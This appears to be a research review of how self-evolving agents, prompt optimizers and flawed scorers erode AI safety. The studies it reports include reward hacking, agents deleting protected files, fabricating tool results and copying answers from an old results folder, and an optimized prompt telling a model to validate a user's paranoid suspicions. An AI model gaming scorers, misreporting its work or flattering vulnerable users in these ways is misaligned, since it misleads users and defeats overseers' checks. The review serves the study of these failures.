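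The LLM wrote the skills from the original run records. Yet when the agent was given the records themselves on SafeAgentBench and AgentHarm, its unsafe action rate stayed within 2 points of its rate with no added text. Turning the records into reusable instructions therefore seems to have created most of the risk on those two benchmarks. The rewriting changed the wording, structure, level of detail and length at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

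### Knowing how and being willing

Zhang and colleagues print one skill for publishing a promotional image. The agent downloads a picture, alters it with an image model, posts the result on Instagram and checks that the post went through. Nothing in the skill is harmful, but the same steps would also work for publishing a faked photograph of a disaster. The skill includes an instruction not to post anything if the editing fails, but no step for deciding whether the picture should be posted.

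Text like this could raise the unsafe action rate in two ways. An agent that would have tried the harmful task and failed might now succeed, because the text gives it the right tool calls in the right order. Or an agent that would have refused might now go ahead because it treats the procedure as a reason to act, as with the phone in the microwave. The paper doesn't separate new violations that replaced refusals from those that replaced failed attempts.

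The difference affects what a developer can do. If the agent has only become better at posting images, it will also be better at posting harmful ones, and weakening the procedure would make it worse at its job. If it has become less willing to refuse, different wording might help. A separate check on its actions could help in either case.

### Checking each action

The researchers tried such a check on Qwen3-30B. Before every tool call, an LLM read the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed call, but not the skills. It then answered "allow" or "block", and a "block" ended the run.

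| Setup | SafeAgentBench: accuracy | Unsafe | AgentHarm: accuracy | Unsafe | LPS-Bench: accuracy | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills, no checker | 62.2 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 22.8 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| No skills, checker | 62.2 | 38.7 | 58.8 | 6.9 | 50.8 | 16.9 |
| Skills, no checker | 70.3 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Skills, checker | 67.6 | 44.0 | 71.9 | 6.9 | 52.3 | 20.0 |

With skills and the checker together, the agent was more accurate and safer than with neither. But even with the checker, the agent broke a rule in 44% of harmful runs on SafeAgentBench, and skills still added 5.3 points to that rate. An LLM judged some of the violations, so if it misses the same unsafe actions as the checker, more of them got through than the table shows.

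The accuracy columns show that skills without the checker score highest on harmless tasks on all three benchmarks. A developer who used that score to decide whether to keep the checker would drop it and lose its protection.

### A workflow chosen for its coding score

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found much larger changes in refusals on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware.

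One experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, which are short programs that decide how often to call a model and what to do with its answers. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and spent 20 rounds improving the workflow on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The researchers then took the version with the highest HumanEval score. Compared with the starting workflow, its accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

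The winning workflow generates three separate answers and then has the model choose the most consistent one. That structure could remove most refusals without making the model more willing to help. Suppose the model refuses each attempt independently with probability 0.363, and the last step always chooses an answer that contains code over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8%. This is close to the measured rate of 5.6%.

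The attempts can't have been fully independent, because the researchers ran the model with little randomness, which tends to make it repeat its answers. The wording of the workflow's prompts may therefore have contributed too. A test with three attempts and no choosing step would help separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

This is a plausible case of correlated change. Trying three times and discarding the odd one out probably helps on coding problems because a good answer can replace a bad one. The same step may treat a refusal as a bad answer and discard it. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which all three attempts produced code for a spam network, but two only simulated contact with its control server. The model chose the third because it followed the request most fully.

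### Accumulated memory and the words around it

In another experiment, Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its runs. Its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. With those strategies in its input, the model refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

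The prompt's wording changed along with the memory. The earlier prompt said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant. The later one also encouraged it to learn from previous successful tasks and use the strategies in the current one. The new wording could reduce refusals even if the memory were empty, and the researchers didn't test it without the memory.

They tested whether more cautious wording would bring refusals back. For the memory, they told the model to treat the entries as reference material and decide for itself. For the workflow, they instructed the choosing step to avoid unsafe answers.

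| Refusals of malicious requests | At the start | After the change | With cautious wording added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In both cases, the extra wording recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. With the warning about memory, the success rate on the software problems stayed at 60%. Selecting prompts by their score on those problems would therefore not favor keeping the warning, and if the optimizer also favored shorter prompts, selection would favor deleting it.

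The researchers also tried both methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, with HumanEval as the source of experience. With a different memory system, refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. They conclude that the workflow did more harm. Successful attacks did rise more with the workflow (28.7 points, against 21.9 with memory), but refusals fell slightly more with memory (34.4 points, against 30.7 with the workflow). The model's refusal rate before learning was also 10 points higher in the memory experiment, so the setup around a model can evidently change refusals by that much on its own.

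Of these two methods, only the workflow search ended by choosing the top scorer. The memory grew out of the agent's runs, and it may also have affected honesty. When given a broken tool, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of cases with memory and 63.3% without, and GPT-4.1 did so in 70% and 60%. With only 30 cases, each difference amounts to three cases.

### Experience that nobody ranked

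*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two systems that let agents save lessons from harmless tasks and reuse them, without selecting between rival versions. Agent Workflow Memory extracts procedures from a fixed set of past runs, while ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons from successes and failures as the agent works. Both put the three most relevant entries in the model's input.

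With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for web-browsing agents, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ReasoningBank, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, it rose from about 52% to over 55%.

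The researchers also controlled for length by replacing the ReasoningBank entries with extra system instructions that filled the same space. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate on BrowserART was 41.2% with no entries, 53.4% with entries and 42.6% with the longer instructions. An LLM wrote the extra instructions, which could include new constraints, so they may have made the agents more careful than neutral filler would. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues used unrelated text, which doesn't have this problem, and led to the same conclusion.

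Retrieving more entries for each request made the agents less safe, even though every entry was harmless. Human annotators read cases in which the entries had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to the actions the entries described, such as lighting something or a general "open, then place" routine.

In other cases, the entries mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it carry out a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. These made up 18% to 39% of the cases on SafeAgentBench, depending on the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share. Some of the earlier safety therefore came from agents failing to produce valid commands. Any selection for agents that produce them would remove that safety, and no wording about caution would be likely to restore it.

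Zhao and colleagues also let agents learn from harmful tasks. When the memory included examples of refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agents started to refuse harmless requests too. A benchmark of harmless tasks counts every such refusal as a failure, so an optimizer using one would tend to discard the refusal examples, and the agent would lose the caution it learned from them.

### A goal-focused instruction written by hand

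Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of one short instruction in *ManagerBench*. The model plays a manager who must choose between two options. One meets the business goal but harms people, and the other is safe but performs worse. In a control set, the option that meets the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The researchers gave each model these scenarios with and without the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters."

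| Model | Safe choice when people are at risk: without | With | Goal achieved when only objects are at risk: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 0.7% | 84.6% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 9.5% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 76.4% | 44.1% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 89.6% | 12.9% | 9.9% |

The researchers adapted the instruction from earlier work, and nobody selected it for its score. But the right-hand columns show that selecting on the control scenarios alone would favor the instruction for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would then almost always choose to harm people when that served its goal. Control scores rose with the instruction in seven of the eight model settings tested. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, for which the same test would have rejected the instruction.

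This shows that a harmless test can favor a dangerous line, but not that optimizers often write such lines. The instruction tells the model to ignore everything except its goal, and few developers who read it would accept it in a customer service prompt. The shoe shop's "Settle every request in a single reply" is much milder. The format may also make models look worse than they would in practice. Models have to pick one of the two options, and Simhi and colleagues count a refusal to choose as a wrong answer, so a model that would ask for a third option gets no credit for it.

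### Did choosing by score cause the change?

None of these studies compared the chosen revisions with revisions kept at random, so the 4.9-point rise over 100 rounds could be due to selection, to how GPT-5.4-nano tends to edit, or to both. The AFlow result comes from one search, for which Shao and colleagues compared the starting point with the winner.

The editor's tendencies are a serious alternative explanation. If GPT-5.4-nano tended to add steps, tool names and advice on recovering from errors, the skills would have become less safe even if the program had accepted revisions at random, because procedures raise the unsafe action rate more than descriptions do. The length controls don't rule this out, because they show only that length alone isn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the skills' length or number of steps changed over the 100 rounds.

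Whether the editor or the scoring rule made the skill riskier matters to the developer, but not to someone using the finished skill. If the editor adds risky detail to every revision, a different editor or a different request to it might solve the problem. If the scoring rule favors the riskier revisions, any editor that offers some variety will lead to the same result, and the developer has to change the scoring rule.

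Another way to get evidence on this, besides random retention, is to test the revisions that the program rejected. The ten runs must have produced roughly a thousand proposed revisions, and the program had already scored each one on harmless tasks. Running the harmful requests on a sample of the rejected revisions, and comparing them with accepted ones from the same rounds, would show whether the higher-scoring revisions were also less safe.

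It is also unclear how much a loop like this selects. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) ran a version of SkillOpt for up to eight rounds. With only one validation run per candidate, the search stalled within four rounds because no later candidate could beat a lucky score. Hu and Tang had suspected this kind of lock-in. Averaging 16 validation runs per candidate raised the average final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%.

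That comparison could also test the safety claim. More accurate scores mean stronger selection, so if choosing by score favors unsafe skills, the loop with 16 validation runs should end with a higher unsafe action rate than the loop with one. If the editor is responsible for the unsafe skills instead, the two loops should end with about the same rate, provided they accept about the same number of revisions.

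There is good evidence that adding usable procedures weakens safety. It comes from several teams and covers skills from different sources, with controls for length. There is fairly good evidence that a revision loop scored on harmless tasks weakens safety further, although it comes mainly from one study's ten runs and one workflow search. Selection itself is a plausible cause, and the AFlow workflow offers a believable mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that selection is responsible.

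### Small models and current ones

All five models in the study by Zhang and colleagues are small, and the other studies used none of the strongest models available in late 2026. Qwen3-30B took unsafe actions on 71% of SafeAgentBench's harmful requests before it had any skills. Results from a model this compliant may not carry over to one that nearly always refuses harmful requests.

Starting out safe doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe, though. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests at the start, yet it had the largest fall in refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on BrowserART and the smallest increase in percentage points, but its relative increase was 35%, the same as GPT-4o's.

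Shao and colleagues also tested seven stronger models on 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received a made-up history in which an unsuitable action, such as giving a refund to anyone who asked a question, had earned the best ratings. In one set of runs, human judges marked all 40 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses as unsafe, compared with 13 of GPT-5's. Without a history, no model gave an unsafe response. Stronger models can apparently differ a lot in how far they follow such records. But the researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary search would produce.

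Studies of many systems report similar results. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found that safety declined with every kind of self-modification, whether agents changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. Nearly all of that evidence comes from text and code, and the survey leaves open whether a loop without human input can keep an agent safe.

Testing the newest models will take larger benchmarks. Suppose a model takes an unsafe action on 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and revising its skills doubles that rate. On the 316 harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues used, the expected number of unsafe actions would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and at either rate most tests would record none. But a company that receives a million harmful requests would see a thousand more unsafe actions.

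## Experiments with a scorer that rewards the wrong behavior

The scorers in the previous experiments graded harmless tasks fairly well but did not measure safety. In other experiments, researchers build a flaw into the scorer, such as points for flattery, and see whether a search over text finds it. Because they know the flaw in advance, they can measure the real quality of the work separately from the faulty score, whereas a developer who doesn't know about a flaw sees only the score.

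### Reward hacking with fixed weights

A model can exploit a scorer even when the model's weights don't change. It adjusts each attempt after seeing the result of the last, and over several attempts it may raise the score while worsening something the score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues (2024; not the team that surveyed deployed agents) call this in-context reward hacking. When GPT-4 rewrote tweets to win more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task.

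*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four models with two tests. The first repeated the tweet experiment. The second used simulated tools, with risks such as privacy leaks and financial losses, and GPT-4 judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely.

| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity rose | Tool tasks with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 22.2% |
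| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 33.1% |

If toxicity only fluctuated at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so 50% is the baseline for the first column. GPT-3.5 barely exceeds that, although its average trend was statistically significant. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

The remedy that Wan and colleagues propose is itself an evolutionary search. The model first lists three to five safety constraints for the task. The program then combines and mutates candidate outputs and selects among them with a scorer that counts safety. With this method, the share of runs in which GPT-4's tweets became more toxic fell to 36.7%, and its rate of unsafe behavior fell to 7.0%. The first improvement is expected, because the program selects tweets partly for low toxicity.

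In-context hacking can end when the conversation ends. Wahi points out that a misleading explanation from one in-context loop may affect a single answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a class of later answers.

### Three planted flaws

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether a prompt optimizer would write that kind of instruction. They ran GEPA in three settings, each with a flawed scorer. For comparison, they also trained models against the same scorers with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

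| Setting | Task | Flaw in the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint toward a wrong answer | It gives points for following the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about incorrect or speculative ideas | It gives points for agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases (rock and roll, roll the dice), then criticize the links | The LLM judge reads the criticism and may reject a link because of it |

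The first two scorers reward bad behavior directly. The third is closer to one a developer could build by accident. None of its rules give points for overconfidence, but acknowledging that a link is weak gives the judge a reason to reject it, so a model scores higher by insisting that its work is correct.

In the sycophancy setting, each user comes with "memories" of earlier conversations. Some users checked advice with doctors or lawyers, while others simply followed it. GEPA's winning prompt told the model to use these memories to classify the user as a skeptic or a believer. The model was to treat a skeptic's suspicion as a delusion or a symptom of stress, but for a believer the instruction was "VALIDATE. The user's suspicion is objectively true". The prompt's sample replies to a person who thinks their tiles are tracking them tell a skeptic that there is no scientific evidence for this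 and that a mental health professional could help, and tell a believer, "You are not paranoid; your awareness is your defense."

Biddulph and Carroll then asked how often a reader could have found the exploit. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described it, and whether the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared the two methods across a range of hacking rates, because a model that hacks more often might also mention the exploit more often. Among GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking, a significant majority described the exploit. In all three settings, trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, the trained models very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to their trust.

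The choice of settings favored GEPA. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. An exploit in a coding task usually takes some planning, so a chain of thought would be more likely to reveal it. They also compared prompts with chains of thought, and only prompts have to contain instructions that another model can follow.

### Deleting the exploit

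Biddulph and Carroll had an LLM edit the prompt to delete only the instructions that described the exploit. They call this prompt sanitization. In general, the faulty score fell, the true score rose and the model hacked less often, so the deleted instructions caused at least part of the hacking.

A developer who keeps choosing prompts by score will reject the sanitized version, because it scores lower than the version that hacks. Biddulph and Carroll also suggest using the prompt to repair the scorer. If the winning prompt tells the model to follow hints, the developer can remove accidental hints from the data. In Word Chain, the developer can hide the model's commentary from the judge.

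They also wrote a program that deletes whatever doesn't contribute to the score. It removed the original sycophancy prompt's detailed rules about bold type, greetings and paragraph order. These rules would have shaped every reply, but apparently they had been selected only because they were in the same prompt as instructions that raised the score.

After both shortening and sanitizing, the sycophancy prompt still told the model to say that there is no scientific evidence and to recommend steps such as therapy. That suits the simulated users, who all have dubious ideas, but it would be poor advice for a person whose suspicion was correct. Removing the exploit therefore doesn't remove instructions that suit only the test's users.

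These experiments show that a prompt optimizer can find an exploit and save it, but not how much of this was due to selection. GEPA's rewriting model receives the scores and may have inferred what the scorer rewards. The sycophancy prompt suggests this, since it opens by telling the model how to "maximize reward". It also sent skeptical users to mental health professionals, which matches a scoring criterion that gave credit for suggesting that the user talk to a human. A run with Chen's control method, which gives the rewriting model no feedback, would show whether keeping the top-scoring prompts is enough to produce the exploit.

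### Text search compared with training

In two of the three settings, no GEPA prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that GEPA may find less with a few large rewrites than reinforcement learning does with many small changes to the weights. They partly closed the gap by showing GEPA sample runs from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning. This helped even when the runs left out the model's chain of thought. A developer could use this method to find out what a trained model has learned, but it also makes the optimizer better at finding exploits.

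In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared text-based methods with reinforcement learning on a larger set of flaws. They built 72 simulated environments from rules that people might exploit. Of these, 32 use real regulations as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain a loophole that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

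The model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a strategy in plain language. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second LLM turns the strategy into actions and calculates the score. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule that closes it, so the iterative methods have to keep finding others.

Four methods had the same number of attempts. Best-of-N makes them all at once, without feedback. IterPrompt shows a fixed model the growing list of new rules. EvoPrompt combines and mutates candidates, and reinforcement learning updates the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

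| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Training found the most loopholes in the real regulations. In an environment based on airline tickets, where the traveler earns points for arriving cheaply, the trained model recommended buying a ticket with a connection in the city the traveler wants to reach and skipping the last flight. It also advised bringing only carry-on luggage and not linking a frequent flyer account. This one strategy matched nine of the ten loopholes that the airline rules later closed.

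On the planted loopholes, text search did as well as training or better. EvoPrompt and reinforcement learning were nearly tied in the realistic setting, and Best-of-N and EvoPrompt beat reinforcement learning in the fictional one. However, training on the real regulations gave a result on the planted loopholes more than 15 points higher than training on the planted loopholes directly. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it is probably a little high.

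Best-of-N found as many real loopholes as EvoPrompt without any evolution, which suggests that the model's initial outputs already contained much of what EvoPrompt found. On a scale from 1 to 4, an LLM judge rated EvoPrompt's strategies 1.9 for feasibility under the real regulations, compared with 2.8 for strategies from reinforcement learning. The judge rated EvoPrompt's strategies highest for severity, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented details about how the institutions work.

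This study gives only indirect evidence about saved prompts, because each strategy is a plan for one set of rules and nobody tested it as an instruction for new tasks. Its refusal results are more directly relevant. The model often refused when the researchers asked it outright for loopholes, but almost never when they asked only for a high score, using Best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The rewriting model in a prompt optimizer is also asked for higher scores, so its safety training may not stop it from writing an exploit.

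### Does a readable prompt reveal what it does?

Biddulph and Carroll argue that prompt optimization makes bad strategies easier to catch, because the optimizer has to put what it learns into words. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a study without a planted exploit. Agents in the study could get information through a designated query channel before acting. Some of the prompts that GEPA produced gave them rules for predicting the information they needed from visible features of the task, so they could succeed without using the channel. The researchers could read these rules directly in the prompts.

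Singhal and colleagues are more worried. Their optimizer, PrefPO, has an LLM compare the outputs of two prompts and then rewrites the losing prompt using the LLM's comments. In a post about the method, they warn that hacked prompts can look reasonable while changing outputs in ways the developer didn't ask for. A developer might read the prompt carefully and still approve it.

Both can be right, because a person can understand every word of a prompt without being able to predict what a model will do with it. The instruction to validate a believer's suspicions is easy to understand, and its effect is easy to predict. But after sanitization, some prompts still contained phrases that caused hacking without telling the model to do anything wrong. One was an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another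 described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some of the hints in Hinted MMLU were fake grading scripts that contained an answer, and the model copied that answer more often when its prompt included this description.

Hacking was still less frequent with these remnants than with the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a person reading the prompt closely could find the odd phrases and consider whether they were exploits. That seems reasonable for a list of words like "Quantum" in a prompt about users' worries. The same check would be much harder with the irrelevant stories that Batorski and colleagues used to raise scores, but Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely uninterpretable prompt.

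Reading the optimized prompt also fails to reveal an exploit that the model was already using. An early version of Word Chain told the model to judge its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to leave it out. After Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid, the optimized prompt could reveal the exploit. Because a prompt describes at most what the optimizer changed, a developer who finds nothing suspicious in it still can't conclude that the system isn't exploiting the scorer.

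An LLM reviewer may miss exploits too. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to review the loopholes it had discovered through reinforcement learning, it flagged only 37% of them on average. It flagged loopholes that raised obvious legal or ethical issues more often than those that depended on an ambiguous procedure. The model was reviewing strategies, but reviewing prompts is a similar task, since a prompt may also follow every stated rule and still defeat the rules' purpose.

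Wahi distinguishes reviewing a change to a prompt from reviewing the outputs that result. Reviewing the change can catch a copied test answer or a blatant instruction to flatter, but only reviewing the outputs can show that a harmless-looking sentence has changed the model's behavior. Reviewing outputs also requires a measure of quality other than the score the optimizer used.

### A judge that passes bad work

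A flawed scorer can also do harm by causing an agent to keep bad text. Some agents keep a library of skills, add new ones as they work, and delete those that seem to lead to failure. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these deletions when the judge makes mistakes. They deliberately changed some of a deterministic scorer's verdicts and followed an agent that wrote reports. They then checked the result on code generation.

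The agent still deleted poorly performing skills when the judge erred in both directions, failing some good work and passing some bad. But when the judge passed enough bad work, the agent stopped deleting skills for poor performance, and no amount of further data fixed this. To see how such a threshold can arise, suppose a skill's true success rate is 30% and the agent deletes any skill with a measured rate below 50%.

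| Judge's errors | Measured success rate | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Yes |
| Fails 30% of good work and passes 30% of bad work | 42% | Yes |
| Passes 20% of bad work | 44% | Yes |
| Passes 30% of bad work | 51% | No |

More tests with the judge in the last row will only confirm the 51%. In this example, a judge that passes more than 28.6% of bad work will keep the skill in use indefinitely. If the judge is right more often than wrong, random errors in both directions pull the measured rate toward 50% but never above it.

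This kind of error removes the selection against bad skills, even when it doesn't favor harmful skills over useful ones. The library then increasingly reflects whatever the rewriting model tends to add. In the Price equation, the covariance term shrinks and the transmission term accounts for more of the change.

The damage can be hard to see. A library with a maximum size keeps dropping skills to make room for new ones, which can look like quality control. *The Blind Curator* separates these forced removals from deletions for poor performance, and finds that deletions for poor performance stopped across the domains and failure rates tested, except when the judge passed almost no bad work. The quality of the agent's output fell only when the false passes also reduced the supply of new skills. Otherwise it held steady, and no overall measure revealed the problem. The paper recommends giving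 the judge samples of work with known defects before deployment and counting how many it passes.

Current judges may often be bad enough for this to matter. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested how well an agent judge could tell successful runs from failed ones when the agents being judged had used skills. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.568, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judge its own skill, revised using mistakes on separate cases, raised this to 0.634. At that balanced accuracy, a judge that passes 90% of good runs also passes 63% of bad ones. A stricter judge with the same balanced accuracy would pass fewer bad runs but reject more good ones.

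Choosing a judge is hardest when there is no answer key. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge's ability to evaluate answers is then limited by its ability to solve the task itself. A judge would therefore be least reliable on difficult tasks, where developers often most want a better skill.

Deleting a bad skill may not undo its effects. In the agents that *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) examines, an LLM sees the current library when it writes new skills, so a bad skill can influence every skill written after it. Without checks, these agents improved until the library reached a certain size, then lost most of their gains. Before adding a skill, the paper's method checks its format, compares runs with and without it on held-out tasks, and has an LLM review it for invented or contradictory advice. These checks rejected some good skills and slowed early progress, but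 the agents kept improving and ended above the best result without checks. The held-out runs still depend on a scorer, so a judge that passes bad work could weaken this safeguard too.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Experiments with a planted flaw can show what a search is able to find, but not how often real scorers have such flaws. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which exploiting the scorer raised the score, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how likely a prompt optimized on an ordinary benchmark is to contain an exploit.

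In the study by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning was clearly ahead on the real regulations but not on the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that most of the opportunity in a planted environment comes from one loophole, while a real regulation has several that interact, so a method has to keep adapting after each one closes. A method's success with a planted flaw may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do with an accidental one.

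Real scorers do have flaws. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to write incorrect code that would pass the tests of existing coding benchmarks, and succeeded on 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym. With samples this small, the true rates could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified by leading models, scores were about 14 points higher on tasks with weak tests than on the others, after adjusting for human-rated difficulty. The models may not have been exploiting the weak tests, because such tests also accept honest mistakes.

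These figures can't be turned into a rate for prompts either. Each piece of incorrect code exploits the tests for one task, but a prompt must work across many. It can exploit only flaws that recur, such as a hint that appears in half the questions or a judge that always prefers confident answers. In Wahi's production case, a prompt came to copy the judge's vocabulary, exploiting a recurring flaw that nobody had planted. To estimate how common such flaws are, researchers could run a prompt optimizer on a large sample of existing benchmarks and independently measure the quality of the winning prompts' outputs. Reading those prompts would help identify the causes, though it would miss any exploit the model was already using.

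## A report from prompt optimization in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes scorer flaws that nobody planted. Wahi ran prompt optimizers in production for several months, on commercial contract analysis, legal compliance checks and code quality ratings. Several times, a scorer flaw determined which prompt won.

### Who proposes, scores and accepts an edit

The contract and compliance prompts go through a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work among four agents.

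1. The Orchestrator runs the current prompt on the test cases. It is the only agent with tools, so only it can run tests or change files.
2. The Critic reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong, without suggesting any wording.
3. The Optimizer turns that explanation into a small edit.
4. The Orchestrator applies fixed checks, such as a limit on the number of changes.
5. The Teacher, another LLM, reads the edit and judges whether it is general, concise and workable.
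6. The Orchestrator applies an approved edit, reruns the training cases and keeps the edit if the pass rate doesn't fall.

The last step accepts ties, whereas SkillOpt keeps only edits that raise the score. Text that doesn't improve the score can therefore build up in the prompt. Ties should be common because most of Wahi's ten test suites have fewer than 20 cases.

Seven suites cover compliance. Each of their cases is one contract clause that a human reviewer had already assessed. The agent earns separate marks for classifying the clause correctly, quoting the right passage, and giving a reason that an LLM judge considers equivalent to the reviewer's. In two contract suites, an LLM judge compares free-form answers with a written expectation.

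For code quality, Wahi used a simpler loop to improve the judge's prompt. The judge rates 54 code directories from 1 to 5, a program compares those ratings with reference ratings, and an LLM rewrites the judge's instructions. Senior engineers provided the reference ratings for 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with the engineers provided the other 39. Wahi admits that this is the kind of reliance on an LLM that the paper argues against.

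### Flaws that decided which prompt won

Wahi counts eleven failures, although the paper lists twelve. The paper sorts them into judge bias, faults in the harness or metric, wrong reference answers, and reward hacking.

In an early version of the code-quality loop, a harness fault let a prompt with no rubric win. The optimizer had replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that the program couldn't read, and the program silently filled in a rating of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because the original judge had tended to give 4s and 5s, which were further from the human ratings. For example, if people rate three directories 2, 3 and 4, a judge that rates them 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by 0.67.

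Another harness fault could cause the system to discard a good prompt. An edit changed the requested output from a single object to a list of findings. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format, which could give the prompt a score of 0%.

In the clearest case of reward hacking, the judge that graded the agent's reasons favored certain standard terms, so the Optimizer added an instruction to begin every reason with a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

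Those percentages probably come from very few cases. No compliance suite has more than 19, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates therefore seem to cover different numbers of cases. The rise is still too large to dismiss as chance, but Wahi gives no figures for precision, and a modest change in precision could go unnoticed in a suite this small.

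Wahi writes that nothing in the edit history had pointed the Optimizer toward the words the judge favored. But the Critic receives failed cases with their verdicts, so its feedback may have passed the judge's preference on to the Optimizer. The same may have happened with GEPA's sycophancy prompt.

Wrong reference answers led the optimizer to remove correct rules. The program that imported the human reviews marked a clause as compliant when a particular phrase was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported this, but the judge marked the report as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt to fix the supposed error. Wahi doesn't say how many labels were wrong or how much the score rose.

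The trait that changed, compliance with the tax rules, was one the scorer was meant to measure. But it measured compliance backwards, so a more thorough search would only have removed the rules more reliably.

### Agents that read the answer key

In early runs, the agents could browse a folder that still held results from previous tests. In one recorded run, the agent worked normally for eleven steps, then found the task ambiguous and looked through the folder. It opened an old results file and copied the expected answer to the current case word for word. Runs like this scored 100% on the 47 cases of the contract-analysis suite. Without tools or old results, the same skill scored 68.1%, or 32 cases.

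The same thing happened on five other suites. The reported score was always 100% for runs that used the answer key, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

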